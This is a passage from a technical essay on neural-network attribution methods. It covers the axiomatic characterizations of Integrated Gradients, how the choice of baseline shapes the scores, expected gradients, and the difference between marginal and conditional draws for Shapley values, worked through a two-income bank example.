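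Suppose a feature that rises by k units follows α^k instead of α when k > 1. Features with the same endpoints still move together, so this path method preserves symmetry. For the applicant with incomes (2, 1), the path is (2α², α), which reaches the ceiling at α = 1/2, when both incomes are 0.5. The scores are (1/2, 1/2), which differ from IG's. Lerma and Lucas call their own counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines because of it. Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that Guided IG also preserves symmetry, but it isn't a path method in the theorem's sense because its path depends on f.

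*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) replaces the faulty claim with several correct ones. It proves that IG is the only monotone method with a single path that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance means that converting a feature to other units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusting the model to match does not change the scores. The bent path above violates this axiom. If the bank records the first income in units twice as large, that income rises by 1 instead of 2, so the path becomes straight and the scores change to (2/3, 1/3). In general, the axiom forces the path to have the same shape for all inputs, and symmetry makes that shape a straight line.

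Their other results don't assume that a method uses a single path. One adds proportionality to linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. If f depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, proportionality requires each score to be proportional to the feature's value. The capped sum is such a function, so the scores must be (2/3, 1/3), which excludes Shapley values. The axiom comes from cost sharing, where investors who put in the same kind of money should share the return in proportion to what they put in. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems less natural for attribution and that its appeal depends on the application. A bank might instead argue that an income above the ceiling deserves no extra credit.

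Another characterization starts from products of powers. For x1^100·x2 with a baseline of zero, the output at (2, 2) is 2^101. Shapley values divide this equally between the features, whereas IG divides it in proportion to their exponents, giving x1 100/101 of it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the equal division naive given the function's structure. But setting either feature to zero would make the output zero, so by that test the two features are equally important.

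A user can learn from these theorems what she accepts by choosing IG, but not whether she should accept it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best method, and they note that in cost sharing no method can have all the desirable properties at once.

### The axioms leave the baseline open

Every axiom in these theorems assumes a given baseline x'. IG satisfies all of them with either (0, 0) or the colleague's incomes, (1, 0), as the baseline, so the axioms are no basis for choosing between them. However, the applicant's incomes get credit only with the baseline (0, 0).

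In Friedman's setting, zero demand is a natural baseline because a project that nobody wants costs nothing. The theorem's rules for dividing a difference carry over to neural networks, but the reason for measuring it from zero does not. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline with no signal and an output near zero, but this is practical advice and not part of its axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues extend the axioms to baseline distributions, so that the scores sum to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines, but the user then has to choose the distribution.

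### One score per feature is too few

Even with a fixed baseline, some reasonable properties are incompatible. Srinivas and Fleuret study piecewise linear functions, such as ReLU networks. On each piece, f(x) = w1·x1 + … + wd·xd + b. A saliency map has weak dependence on the input if it depends on x only through the slopes and constant of the piece that contains x. The gradient has this property.

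The usual definition of completeness conflicts with weak dependence. Below the ceiling, the capped sum equals x1 + x2, so complete scores with a baseline of zero must add up to x1 + x2. That total varies within the piece, but weak dependence requires the scores to stay fixed there.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove more than this, because they use a looser definition of completeness. It requires only that some formula recover f(x) − f(x') from x, x' and the maps at both points, so the scores don't have to sum to anything. The slopes of a linear model are then complete, because multiplying them by x − x' and adding up the results gives f(x) − f(x').

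The proof is by counting. If x and x' are on different pieces, f(x) − f(x') depends on 2d + 1 numbers, which are the d slopes of each piece and the difference between the two constants. The two maps contain only 2d scores, so there must be two functions that have the same maps but differ in at least one of those numbers. If a formula could recover f(x) − f(x'), it would return the same result for both functions at every x and x' on those pieces. Because the pieces are whole regions, the two functions would then need to have the same slopes and the same difference between constants, which is a contradiction.

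If the bank raised its ceiling from 1 to 2, the applicant's score at (2, 1) would double. The gradient there would still be (0, 0), so no formula that uses only this gradient can distinguish the two models.

The count assumes that the scores vary continuously with the slopes and constants. Otherwise, one score could encode two numbers by interleaving their digits, though such a heatmap would be useless to a reader. The conflict also disappears if x and x' are on the same piece, because the constants cancel, or if the network has no constants.

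IG satisfies completeness but not weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with the piecewise function from the discussion of blended inputs. IG ranks that function's features differently at (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4), although both points are on the same piece.

Their own solution is to give scores to the constants inside the network, called biases, as well as to the features. For a ReLU network,

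f(x) = sum of (slope in xi)·xi + sum of (slope in bias bk)·bk

These full gradients satisfy both properties and need no baseline. In the one-ReLU counterexample, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the income still gets a score of 0, the 1 outside the ReLU gets 1, and the 1 inside gets 0. An engineer can correctly read this as "the output is at its ceiling". This helps an applicant less, because an applicant can't change a constant in the bank's model.

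For images, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the pixel and bias scores into a single heatmap, which they call FullGrad. Because this heatmap has one score per pixel, their theorem applies to it too. The best way of combining the scores depended on the task. Taking absolute values helped in their tests on photographs but made the map worse at identifying which strokes to erase to turn an 8 into a 3.

### Sensitivity-n

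Ancona and colleagues instead require the scores to predict the effect of removing several features together. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every group of n features, their scores sum to the drop in output after setting all n to zero. Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition. If n is the total number of features, the property is completeness with a baseline of zero.

The applicant's two incomes show why scores can't always satisfy both Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-2. Sensitivity-1 requires both scores to be 0, as they are under occlusion, but Sensitivity-2 requires them to sum to 1.

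Ancona and colleagues state that gradient × input, IG, DeepLIFT, occlusion and the related method ε-LRP satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n if and only if the model is linear. Their proof assumes that any non-linear model has two features that interact, but x1² + x2² is non-linear and its features don't interact. IG and occlusion both give the scores (x1², x2²) for this function, which predict the effect of every removal exactly. Gradient × input gives twice these scores. For IG and occlusion, the condition should be that each feature's effect doesn't depend on the other features.

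Because features rarely have such separate effects in deep networks, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method comes. For each input and each n, they drew 100 random groups of n features and computed the correlation between the groups' summed scores and the actual changes in output. They varied n from 1 to about 80% of the features and averaged the correlations over 1,000 inputs per dataset. The models classified handwritten digits, small and large photographs, and film reviews. The digit tests used two network designs, each with four activation functions.

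Occlusion was best for very small groups of features, and its correlation fell steadily as the group size n grew in every experiment. For larger groups, the paper recommends IG or DeepLIFT, which capture more of the interactions between features. These two nearly agreed except on the LSTM for film reviews, where DeepLIFT's problem with products appeared. On a shallow network for the same reviews, all methods gave the same scores and the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every n, so each word probably contributed separately to the network's output. On Inception V3, the large photograph classifier, the gradient-based methods often got the sign of a contribution wrong.

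Correlation is a lenient measure because it ignores scale. Gradient × input would have a correlation of 1 on x1² + x2² even though it doubles every score. The groups also consisted of randomly scattered pixels, which seldom cover a whole ear or wheel, so the results may not hold when objects are removed.

The test also depends on what zero represents in the data. Ancona and colleagues scaled the digit images so that the background is −1 and the strokes are 1, which makes zero a mid-grey. "Removing" a background pixel by setting it to zero therefore adds a grey dot to the image, and the correlations partly measure how well each method predicts the network's response to such dots.

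## What a fixed baseline says about a feature's absence

In the games that gave rise to Shapley values, absence is well defined because a player either joins a coalition or stays out, and the game has a value in both cases. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that most models don't allow a feature to be left out this way. A user who wants to leave out an applicant's income therefore has to enter a different income. The model may have learned something about people with that income, so the meaning of "absent" depends on which income the user enters.

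### Zero and black

Zero is the usual baseline, and it has a plausible meaning for income but not for blood sugar. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a model trained on health records that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A level of 0 would be fatal, so it is a poor way to represent a missing measurement.

Suppose this model estimates a patient's risk at 0.9 if her blood sugar is 0 and at 0.1 if it is normal, with all other features at their baseline values. With a baseline of zero, a healthy patient's blood sugar gets a score of −0.8. This score only distinguishes her from someone with a fatal reading, although it looks like strong evidence of good health. A patient whose recorded level is 0 gets a score of 0 for it, because her value equals the baseline's. The explanation therefore can't show that her estimated risk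 is 0.9 because of her blood sugar.

A feature whose value equals its baseline value gets a score of zero. In IG, this follows from the factor xi − x'i. Occlusion, Shapley values and DeepLIFT also give it zero, because replacing a value with itself changes nothing. With a black baseline, black pixels get a score of zero even if they make up the object. In one of the article's photographs, the network correctly classifies a killer whale, but the heatmap doesn't highlight its black parts. A white baseline would instead give the white patches a score of zero, and any other constant colour would do the same to pixels of that colour.

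The effect also applies to nearly black pixels. If two pixels have brightness 0.05 and 1 and the same average slope along the path, the darker one gets a twentieth of the other's score. Captum allows users to leave out the factor xi − x'i, which would make dark pixels visible in the attribution map again, but the scores would then be average slopes and no longer sum to f(x) − f(x').

The blind spot is defensible if the baseline represents missing features, because a feature that is missing from the input shouldn't get credit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends black for object recognition because a black image is a valid input and contains no objects. But the absence of objects in an all-black image doesn't make each black pixel uninformative in other images. A black area with the outline of a whale, for example, is good evidence of a whale.

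### Zero on a shifted scale

Zero can also stand for different things in different encodings. Suppose the bank's database stores the first income with 1 added to it, and the developers adjust the model to subtract the 1. Every applicant still gets the same score, but a stored zero now stands for an income of −1, so a baseline of zeros means (−1, 0) on the original scale.

For the two-feature example, min(1, x1 + x2), the output at this baseline is −1. On the path to (2, 1), the sum of the incomes rises from −1 to 3 and reaches the ceiling halfway, so the average slope is 1/2. The incomes change by 3 and 1, so the IG scores are (1.5, 0.5) instead of (2/3, 1/3). The total doubles, and the first income's share rises from two thirds to three quarters, although no decision has changed.

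This doesn't contradict the theorem that IG satisfies affine scale invariance, because the theorem assumes that the user converts the baseline along with the input. Someone who enters zero on both scales hasn't done so. The same mistake is easy to make with temperatures, where zero is the freezing point of water in Celsius but absolute zero in kelvins.

Kindermans and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2017 with networks that read handwritten digits. They shifted every pixel value by a constant and changed the first layer to compensate, so the original and modified networks gave the same outputs. IG's heatmaps for the two networks differed when the baseline was all zeros. They were the same when the baseline was a black image, because the value for black shifts with the data. *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) cites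 this work as evidence that the zero baseline is unreliable.

The experiment is evidence against defining a baseline by its numerical value rather than by what it depicts. Many networks subtract the average image from their inputs, so for them zero is grey rather than black. A black baseline passes the test, but it still gives no attribution to the black pixels of the killer whale.

A yes/no field raises the same issue. With a baseline of zero, a home owner's housing status can get credit if the form stores 1 for owners and 0 for tenants, but never if it stores 0 for owners and 1 for tenants.

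### Mean and blur

When the baseline is the population mean, an "absent" feature is one set to its average value. If the developers standardise the data by subtracting each feature's mean, a baseline of zeros is the mean. A feature near its mean then gets little credit, which Higgs and colleagues consider right because ordinary conditions do little to explain why a forecast differs from the average one.

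The average of many real inputs may not be a realistic input, however. If 60% of applicants own a home, the average applicant owns 0.6 of one. Higgs and colleagues warn of the same problem with weather data, where the mean state may never occur, especially when there are many variables. Their Lorenz-63 system has three variables, x, y and z, which change at these rates:

dx/dt = σ·(y − x)

dy/dt = x·(ρ − z) − y

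dz/dt = x·y − β·z

The system moves around two lobes that mirror each other, so x and y average about 0 in the long run. But if both are exactly 0, their rates of change are also 0, so they stay at 0 while z decays. If the system were set to its mean state, it would therefore stop moving between the lobes. The raw zero state is no better as a baseline because it is an unstable equilibrium, which Higgs and colleagues describe as lying outside the states the system visits. For weather models, they suggest using the average for that day of the year, a reference forecast, or another forecast from the same ensemble (a set of forecasts with slightly different starting points).

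A blurred copy of the photograph, which Fong and Vedaldi used to represent missing information, stays closer to the input. Here, "absent" means that fine detail is gone, while the rough layout and colours remain. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* finds this intuitive but notes that it favours detail, because pixels that resemble their neighbours change little. A row of seven pixels shows why. The blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, and the pixels beyond both ends are black:

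| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred copy | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

With a blurred baseline, a pixel in the middle of a white object gets a score of zero under any model, because blurring leaves its colour unchanged. A black baseline could give that pixel a nonzero score. Blurring therefore assigns zero to pixels inside every evenly coloured area, rather than to pixels of one colour, so a heatmap that traces the edges of an object may reflect the baseline rather than the network.

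The user also has to choose the width of the blur. If the blur is narrow, the network may still recognise the object in the baseline, which leaves little difference in output to explain. If it is very wide, the baseline approaches a single colour, and pixels close to that colour receive little attribution even when they matter to the output.

### Maximum distance and noise

The maximum distance baseline avoids blind spots by setting every feature to whichever end of its valid range is farther from its actual value. Dark pixels become white and bright pixels become black, so every pixel differs from the baseline by at least half the range. But this makes the baseline a rough negative of the original photograph. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* argues that it contains a lot of information about the photograph and so doesn't represent missing information.

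In the two-feature example, suppose both incomes can range from 0 to 3. The farthest value from a first income of 2 is 0, and the farthest from a second income of 1 is 3, so the baseline is (0, 3). An applicant with these baseline incomes also has a score of 1. On the path from the baseline to (2, 1), the first income rises by as much as the second falls, so their sum stays at 3. IG therefore gives both incomes an attribution of 0, even though both differ from the baseline as much as they can.

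A random image can also represent the absence of objects. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* accepts noise as an alternative to black but says that black may show edges more cleanly. With noise, the blind spots are scattered, and their positions change from one random image to the next. If the baseline's pixel values are uniformly random, about one in ten will differ from mid-grey by less than 5% of the full range, so about one in ten mid-grey pixels in the input will get low scores by chance.

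A single randomly drawn baseline can also miss the difference one wants to explain. If both baseline incomes are uniformly random between 0 and 3, the probability that their sum is below the ceiling of 1 is 1/18. Otherwise, the function is constant along the whole path to (2, 1), and IG gives (0, 0). Averaging over many draws makes the result depend less on chance, but the baseline is then a distribution rather than a fixed input.

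### Inputs with a neutral output

One can also choose a baseline by the model's output on it instead of by its appearance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* advises choosing one whose output is close to zero. The scores then sum to roughly f(x), so one can read them as dividing up the prediction without mentioning the baseline.

Checking for an output near zero rules out some baselines but leaves many others. In the two-feature example, the output is 0 wherever the incomes sum to 0, including cases where one of them is a loss:

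| Baseline | Output at baseline | IG score of x1 | IG score of x2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (2, −2) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On each path the sum rises from 0 to 3 and reaches the ceiling a third of the way along, so the average slope is always 1/3 and only the differences from the baseline vary. The first income is already 2 in the baseline (2, −2), so the second gets all the credit. With the baseline (−1, 1), the first gets all the credit. The baseline (5, −5) gives the first income a score of −1 and the second a score of 2. Each pair of scores sums to 1, so neither the output at the baseline nor completeness helps to choose between them.

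*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* warns of a similar case with images, where tiny changes to a picture of a microscope can bring its score for "elephant" to zero. The altered picture passes the check for a baseline, but its features could show up in the explanation. The paper therefore also recommends that a baseline have "a complete absence of signal". This rules out the microscope and, with some common sense, the applicant whose income and losses cancel out. But we again have to decide which input has no signal.

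For a classifier with two classes, a neutral output can also mean a probability of 0.5 for each. According to Morasso and colleagues, Izzo and colleagues compared a baseline on this decision boundary with an all-zero input and the maximum distance baseline, using credit card and synthetic data. Morasso and colleagues define the best baseline as the point on the boundary that lies within the training data and is closest to the input. Their algorithm finds points on the boundary by moving an input towards random examples of whichever class the model currently considers less likely, in steps that get shorter as the probability approaches 0.5.

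They prefer the closest point because a longer path may cross the boundary several times, which they say makes the accumulated gradients meaningless. That claim seems too strong, since the scores still sum to f(x) − f(x') however many times the path crosses the boundary. But a short path does avoid changes in output that have little to do with the input.

The bank's classifier, with logits min(1, x1 + x2) for "approve" and 0 for "reject", illustrates the rule. If losses are possible, all three baselines in the table lie on its boundary. The boundary point closest to (2, 1) is (0.5, −0.5), and IG gives (1/2, 1/2) for the "approve" logit. For an applicant with incomes of 3 and 0, the closest point is (1.5, −1.5), and the scores are again (1/2, 1/2), although her second income is zero. The shortest route to the boundary changes both incomes equally because the model weights them equally, so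 the scores reflect the direction of the boundary more than the applicant's circumstances.

The closest point also depends on the units. If the bank records the first income in units twice as large, the scores for (2, 1) change to (0.8, 0.2). If no real applicant has a loss but some have no income, (0, 0) is the only candidate within the data, and the scores return to (2/3, 1/3).

Morasso and colleagues also want the signs of the scores to be easy to interpret, and in their tests the closest baseline gave only positive scores, largely because of the geometry. For the model x1 − x2 (income minus debts) at the input (2, 1), the closest point with an output of 0 is (1.5, 1.5), and IG gives (0.5, 0.5). Debts get a positive score because they are lower than the baseline's, so the score no longer shows that debts count against an applicant. Morasso and colleagues therefore recommend looking at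 the average gradient and the difference x − x' separately. Here the average gradient is (1, −1), which shows that debts lower the output.

The evidence for these guidelines comes from four synthetic datasets, ranging from one with two features to a set of 2,500 simulated brain images with 5,290 features each. On the two datasets with two features, the algorithm found the same boundary as SplineCAM, an exact method. This confirms that the algorithm can find the boundary, but not that the boundary is the right reference. The guidelines also don't apply directly to models that predict a quantity such as temperature, because these have no boundary between classes.

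### An example of another class

A baseline can also be a clear example of another class. *GANMEX* uses a generative network to make an artificial image that resembles the input but belongs to a chosen class. To explain why a model classifies a photograph as a cat rather than a dog, *GANMEX* would use a similar picture of a dog as the baseline. "Absent" then means that a dog's features have replaced the cat's. Fur that looks the same in both pictures gets no credit, which is right for this question but would mislead someone who wants to know how the model recognises a cat at all.

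In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) use such a baseline for heart recordings. They recorded 54 people during seven activities, from sitting to running, and used a network that recognises the activity from the recording with 98.5% accuracy. Their baseline is a recording made while sitting. They chose it over a baseline of zeros because no physiological state produces a recording of zeros, and because cardiologists compare a recording with a normal or resting one. Since sitting is one of the seven activities, the scores for a recording of someone walking explain why the network chose "walking" rather than "sitting".

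The features here are points in time, and the same point may fall on a spike in one recording and between heartbeats in the other. Subtracting one recording from the other would then produce differences unrelated to the activity. Getnet and colleagues therefore shift the resting recording by up to one heartbeat, choosing the shift that gives the largest absolute inner product with the other recording.

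The highest scores fell near the P and T waves, two small waves before and after the main spike of each heartbeat, and the lowest around the spike itself. Getnet and colleagues' explanation is that exercise changes the shape of the spike less than it changes the shape of the small waves. The alignment may also contribute. The spike is the largest part of the signal, so the best position probably places one spike on top of another. Where they coincide, x − x' is small, and so is the score. The low scores therefore suggest that the spike doesn't distinguish walking from sitting, but they don't show that the network would work without it.

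### The zero embedding

For text, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends an embedding of all zeros for each word. No word has this embedding, so it isn't a valid input. The paper argues that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so the zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. "Absent" then means "of no importance to this model", which is closer to what users want than what a black pixel represents. But the argument holds only for models in which training has this effect. One could also add the same vector to every embedding and subtract it in the next layer, which would leave the outputs unchanged but make the zero vector stand for a different point, as happened with the shifted income.

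The zero embedding has produced useful explanations in practice. The paper applied it to a network that predicts what type of answer a question requires. The phrase "how many" got high scores for numerical answers, as expected, but the name "charles" also counted as evidence for a yes/no question. A developer can recognise the second result as a flaw in the model without deciding what the zero vector represents.

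For a language model trained to predict masked words, the mask token represents an unknown word, whereas the zero embedding represents no particular word.

### Absence or contrast

A baseline can either represent the absence of information or serve as the reference point in a comparison that the user has chosen.

The case for using absence as the baseline builds on the everyday notion of blame in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. An applicant who asks why she got her score usually has no other applicant in mind. If an input without information exists, it can serve as the baseline for everyone, which makes attribution scores comparable across applicants. Getnet and colleagues acknowledge that the zero baseline has this advantage, although they reject that baseline for heart recordings.

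Merrick and Taly argued in 2020 that explanations should be treated as contrasts, in which the reference is part of the question. Higgs and colleagues describe an example from climate research. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to predict the global mean temperature from a map of one year's temperatures, then explained its prediction for 2022 with three baselines. With a baseline of zero, the scores explained why the network predicted 15.4 °C rather than 0 °C, and the credit went broadly to the tropics and subtropics, which receive the most sunlight. With the average map for 1850–1880, the scores explained why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and they highlighted land areas and mid-latitude oceans. With the map for 2025, the scores explained only why 2022 was 0.3 °C cooler than that year, and all of them were small.

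None of these maps is a correction of the others, and the same is true of the attributions in the table with the three neutral baselines. Compared with someone who has the same first income but a loss of 2 on the second, the applicant scores higher entirely because of her second income. The attribution (0, 1) is therefore correct for that comparison, although the comparison is a strange one to make.

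The hard cases also aren't errors if we read the scores as contrasts with the baseline. A patient with a blood sugar level of 0 doesn't differ in blood sugar from a baseline of 0, and the black parts of a whale don't distinguish it from a black image. But these comparisons are useless to a doctor or a developer.

This reading gives too much freedom to whoever chooses the baseline. A bank that wants to draw attention away from an applicant's income could pick a baseline with the same income. Baselines that depend on the input, such as the closest point on the boundary, also compare each applicant with a different person, so the scores for a feature can't be used to rank applicants.

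Reading the scores as a contrast with the baseline is still the safer default, because that reading is true of every baseline. To read them as the effect of a feature's absence, we also need a reason to think that the model treats the baseline value as missing information. A bank would have such a reason if its form had a box for "income not stated" and the training data included many people who ticked it.

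### Reporting the baseline

Sarpong and Commey take a similar view in their survey. They count dependence on the baseline as a failure only if a study doesn't state its baseline or presents its scores as the one correct explanation. Otherwise, they call the dependence "the correct behaviour".

One proposed checklist for studies that use attributions has ten items and is meant as a suggestion to authors and reviewers, not an agreed standard. The items include the baseline, the output that the scores explain, what counts as a feature, and how the study processed the scores for display. In the sample report for an image classifier, the baseline is a copy of the image with a blur of 30 pixels, and the path has 200 steps.

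Sarpong and Commey's advice on which baseline to choose has less support. They call zero "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or mean image, citing *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. But that article also describes the blurred baseline's bias towards detail, and according to Morasso and colleagues, it found that none of its baselines was optimal. Morasso and colleagues also cite a comparison by Arras and colleagues in which mean values gave better results than zero. This supports part of the advice, but only for the task they tested.

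The checklist item on baselines could also specify that studies state the baseline in the data's original units, along with the model's output for it. Otherwise, two studies could both report a baseline of zero when one used a black image and the other a grey one, because only the second had subtracted the average image from its data. The output would also help readers see what total the scores divide up. For the applicant with incomes of 2 and 1, that total is 1 with the baseline (0, 0) and 2 with (−1, 0).

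## Replacing a feature with draws from a distribution

Any fixed baseline gives a score of zero to features that match it. Computing the scores against many baselines and averaging them can reduce this problem. A black pixel matches a black image, but it differs from the pixel in the same position in most photographs, so its average score can be nonzero.

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, extend integrated gradients (IG) in this way and call the result expected gradients. If x' comes from a baseline distribution D and α is uniformly random between 0 and 1, the score of feature i is

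EGi = average over x' and α of (xi − x'i) · ∂f/∂xi(x' + α·(x − x'))

For a fixed reference x', averaging over α gives the ordinary IG score, so expected gradients is the average of IG scores over the references. Its scores sum to f(x) minus the average output over the references.

In the two-feature example, the baselines (0, 0), (2, −2) and (−1, 1) gave IG scores of (2/3, 1/3), (0, 1) and (1, 0). If D gives each baseline a probability of one third, the average is (5/9, 4/9). These scores sum to 1 because the output is 0 at all three baselines. But none of the baselines gives these scores on its own, so an applicant can't read them as a comparison with any particular person.

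To estimate the average, one draws pairs of x' and α and computes one gradient per pair. Random draws converge slowly. With 100 pairs in this example, the score of x1 would typically be off by about 0.1, whereas 100 evenly spaced steps bring the IG score for (0, 0) within 0.01 of its exact value. Erion and colleagues designed the method for training, where they penalise a network for undesirable attributions, such as very different scores for neighbouring pixels. One pair per training example is enough there because the errors average out over many examples.

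They also compared attribution methods on synthetic data with correlated features, using 18 metrics that test whether a method finds the most important features. Expected gradients beat IG on 17 of them, mostly by small margins (3.731 to 3.667 on the first, where plain gradients scored 0.096). The reported p-value of 0.00007, the probability of at least 17 heads in 18 coin tosses, overstates the evidence because the 18 metrics all concern the same kind of data and are not independent.

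### Choosing the distribution

The user now has to choose a distribution D instead of a single baseline x'. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* asks whether this only postpones the problem of choosing a baseline. It suggests using the training data as D, because supervised learning already assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution. A feature then counts as "absent" when its value is taken from another example in the training data, such as another applicant or photograph.

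This helps the patient whose blood sugar level is 0. Her level differs from almost everyone else's in the records, so it can get credit for her high risk. But averaging doesn't always remove the blind spot. In a linear model, the average of wi·(xi − x'i) over the references is wi times the difference between xi and the mean, so expected gradients gives the same scores as IG with the mean as its baseline. A feature at its mean gets zero however large its weight, because the references above and below it cancel out.

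The scores also depend on the population from which the bank draws its references. If it draws them only from applicants at the ceiling, the output is constant on every path to (2, 1) and both incomes get zero. If it draws them from people with no income, the scores are (2/3, 1/3). A bank that keeps records only of successful applicants could end up with the first distribution without choosing it.

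Knowledge of the field can guide the choice of references. Martino and Tschiatschek cite work in particle physics by Bardhan and colleagues, who averaged over references from background events and got more meaningful scores than with a reference of zeros. They also cite a proposal to weight candidate references by their suitability, which requires a criterion for suitability. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) applies averaging beyond IG, to DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and to Shapley values.

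### Marginal and conditional draws

Computing Shapley values involves removing some features while others keep their actual values. Let S be the set of features that keep their values, and let v(S) be the average output over random draws of the other features. Marginal draws come from the whole dataset, whatever the values of the features in S, while conditional draws come only from cases that share those values.

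Suppose the bank removes the income of an applicant who has a large mortgage. Marginal draws replace it with the income of any applicant, which might be zero. Conditional draws use only the incomes of people with mortgages of that size. Researchers also call marginal draws "interventional" or "off-manifold" and conditional draws "observational" or "on-manifold". The data manifold is the region where realistic inputs lie.

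Marginal draws break only the connection between the removed features and the remaining ones. If the bank removes income and debts together, it takes both replacements from the same person. Taking them from two different people is a separate method, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that it can change the sum of the scores. In their example, the model is x1·x2 and the two features are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The average output is 1/2 if both values come from one person and 1/4 if they come from different people. The output at (1, 1) is 1, so the scores there sum to 1/2 in the first case and 3/4 in the second.

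A model that ignores one of its features shows clearly how marginal and conditional draws differ. Let f(x1, x2) = x1 and let the input be (1, 1). Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The expected value of one feature given the other is therefore 0.9 times the other's value, so if we know only that x2 = 1, the conditional average of x1 is 0.9.

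| Features that keep their values | v(S), marginal draws | v(S), conditional draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over the two orders in which the features can be added. With marginal draws, x1 adds 1 in both orders and x2 adds nothing, so the scores are (1, 0). With conditional draws, x2 adds 0.9 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is 0.45. x1 adds 1 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its score is 0.55.

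The conditional scores of (0.55, 0.45) violate Sensitivity(b), which requires a score of zero for any feature the function doesn't depend on. They also change with that feature's value. At (1, −1), the model's output is still 1, but the scores are (1.45, −0.45).

### The case for marginal draws

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat attribution as a causal question about the model. They distinguish an applicant's real income from the number entered into the model. Someone can change this number without changing the other entries, whatever determines real incomes. Fixing some entries therefore leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, and averaging the model's output over that distribution gives the marginal v(S). Conditional draws instead treat x2 = 1 as evidence about x1. This inference, which the model does not perform,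 produces the 0.9 in the table.

Shapley values satisfy their own axioms, including a version of Sensitivity(b), but these axioms apply to v rather than to f. With conditional draws, v depends on whether x2 is known even though f ignores x2.

SHAP is a software package for computing Shapley values. Its creators, Lundberg and Lee, defined v(S) with conditional draws but approximated them with marginal ones, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal draws give the right quantity, and they object to attempts to improve the package with better conditional estimates.

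They tested both kinds of draws on linear functions, taking the correct score to be a feature's weight times its distance from the mean. In one test, they picked four features at random from smartphone recordings of people's movements, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. Marginal draws came closer to the scores they took as correct. But for a linear model, those scores are exactly the marginal Shapley values, so marginal draws could deviate from them only through estimation error. The test shows how far apart the two kinds of scores can be in real data, but not which kind is right.

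Sundararajan and Najmi add a practical objection. Few people have exactly the same income, so the applicant may be the only person in the data with hers. If all her values are unique, any one of them identifies her record, and v(S) equals f(x) as soon as S contains a single feature. Every feature then gets the same score, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data had this effect for a linear model of diabetes that used only three of its ten features, so the seven unused features also got nonzero scores. Treating similar values as equal avoids the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar the values have to be.

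They also claim that conditional scores violate linearity. Their example uses the functions y² and x at (5, 5), where the score of y for the sum of the functions differs from the sum of its scores for each function. But they leave x out of the calculation for y² and y out of the calculation for x. If every calculation includes both features, y gets 11.25 for y², 2 for x, and 13.25 for their sum, as linearity requires. The example is better evidence of another problem, that conditional scores depend on which unused features one includes.

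### The case for conditional draws

Marginal draws can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) presents this as the clearest reason to avoid such draws. A network's output for such an input may be arbitrary. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label any image with many random black pixels as "dog". If the attribution method removes pixels by making them black, this tendency can strongly affect the explanation for a photograph of a dog.

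Frye and colleagues also point out that two models can agree on all realistic inputs and still get different marginal scores. Suppose x2 always equaled x1. A bank could then replace the model f = x1 with g = x2 without changing any decision. The marginal scores would switch from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but the conditional scores would stay at (0.5, 0.5).

This matters if x1 is a sensitive attribute such as sex. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The predictions stayed the same for 98.5% of the data, but the marginal score for sex, averaged over the data, dropped to zero. The conditional scores were similar before and after the extra training.

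Sundararajan and Najmi have the opposite worry about fairness, that a conditional score could convince an auditor that a model uses a feature when it doesn't. Both warnings are justified, because whether a model uses the entry for sex doesn't determine whether its decisions vary with sex.

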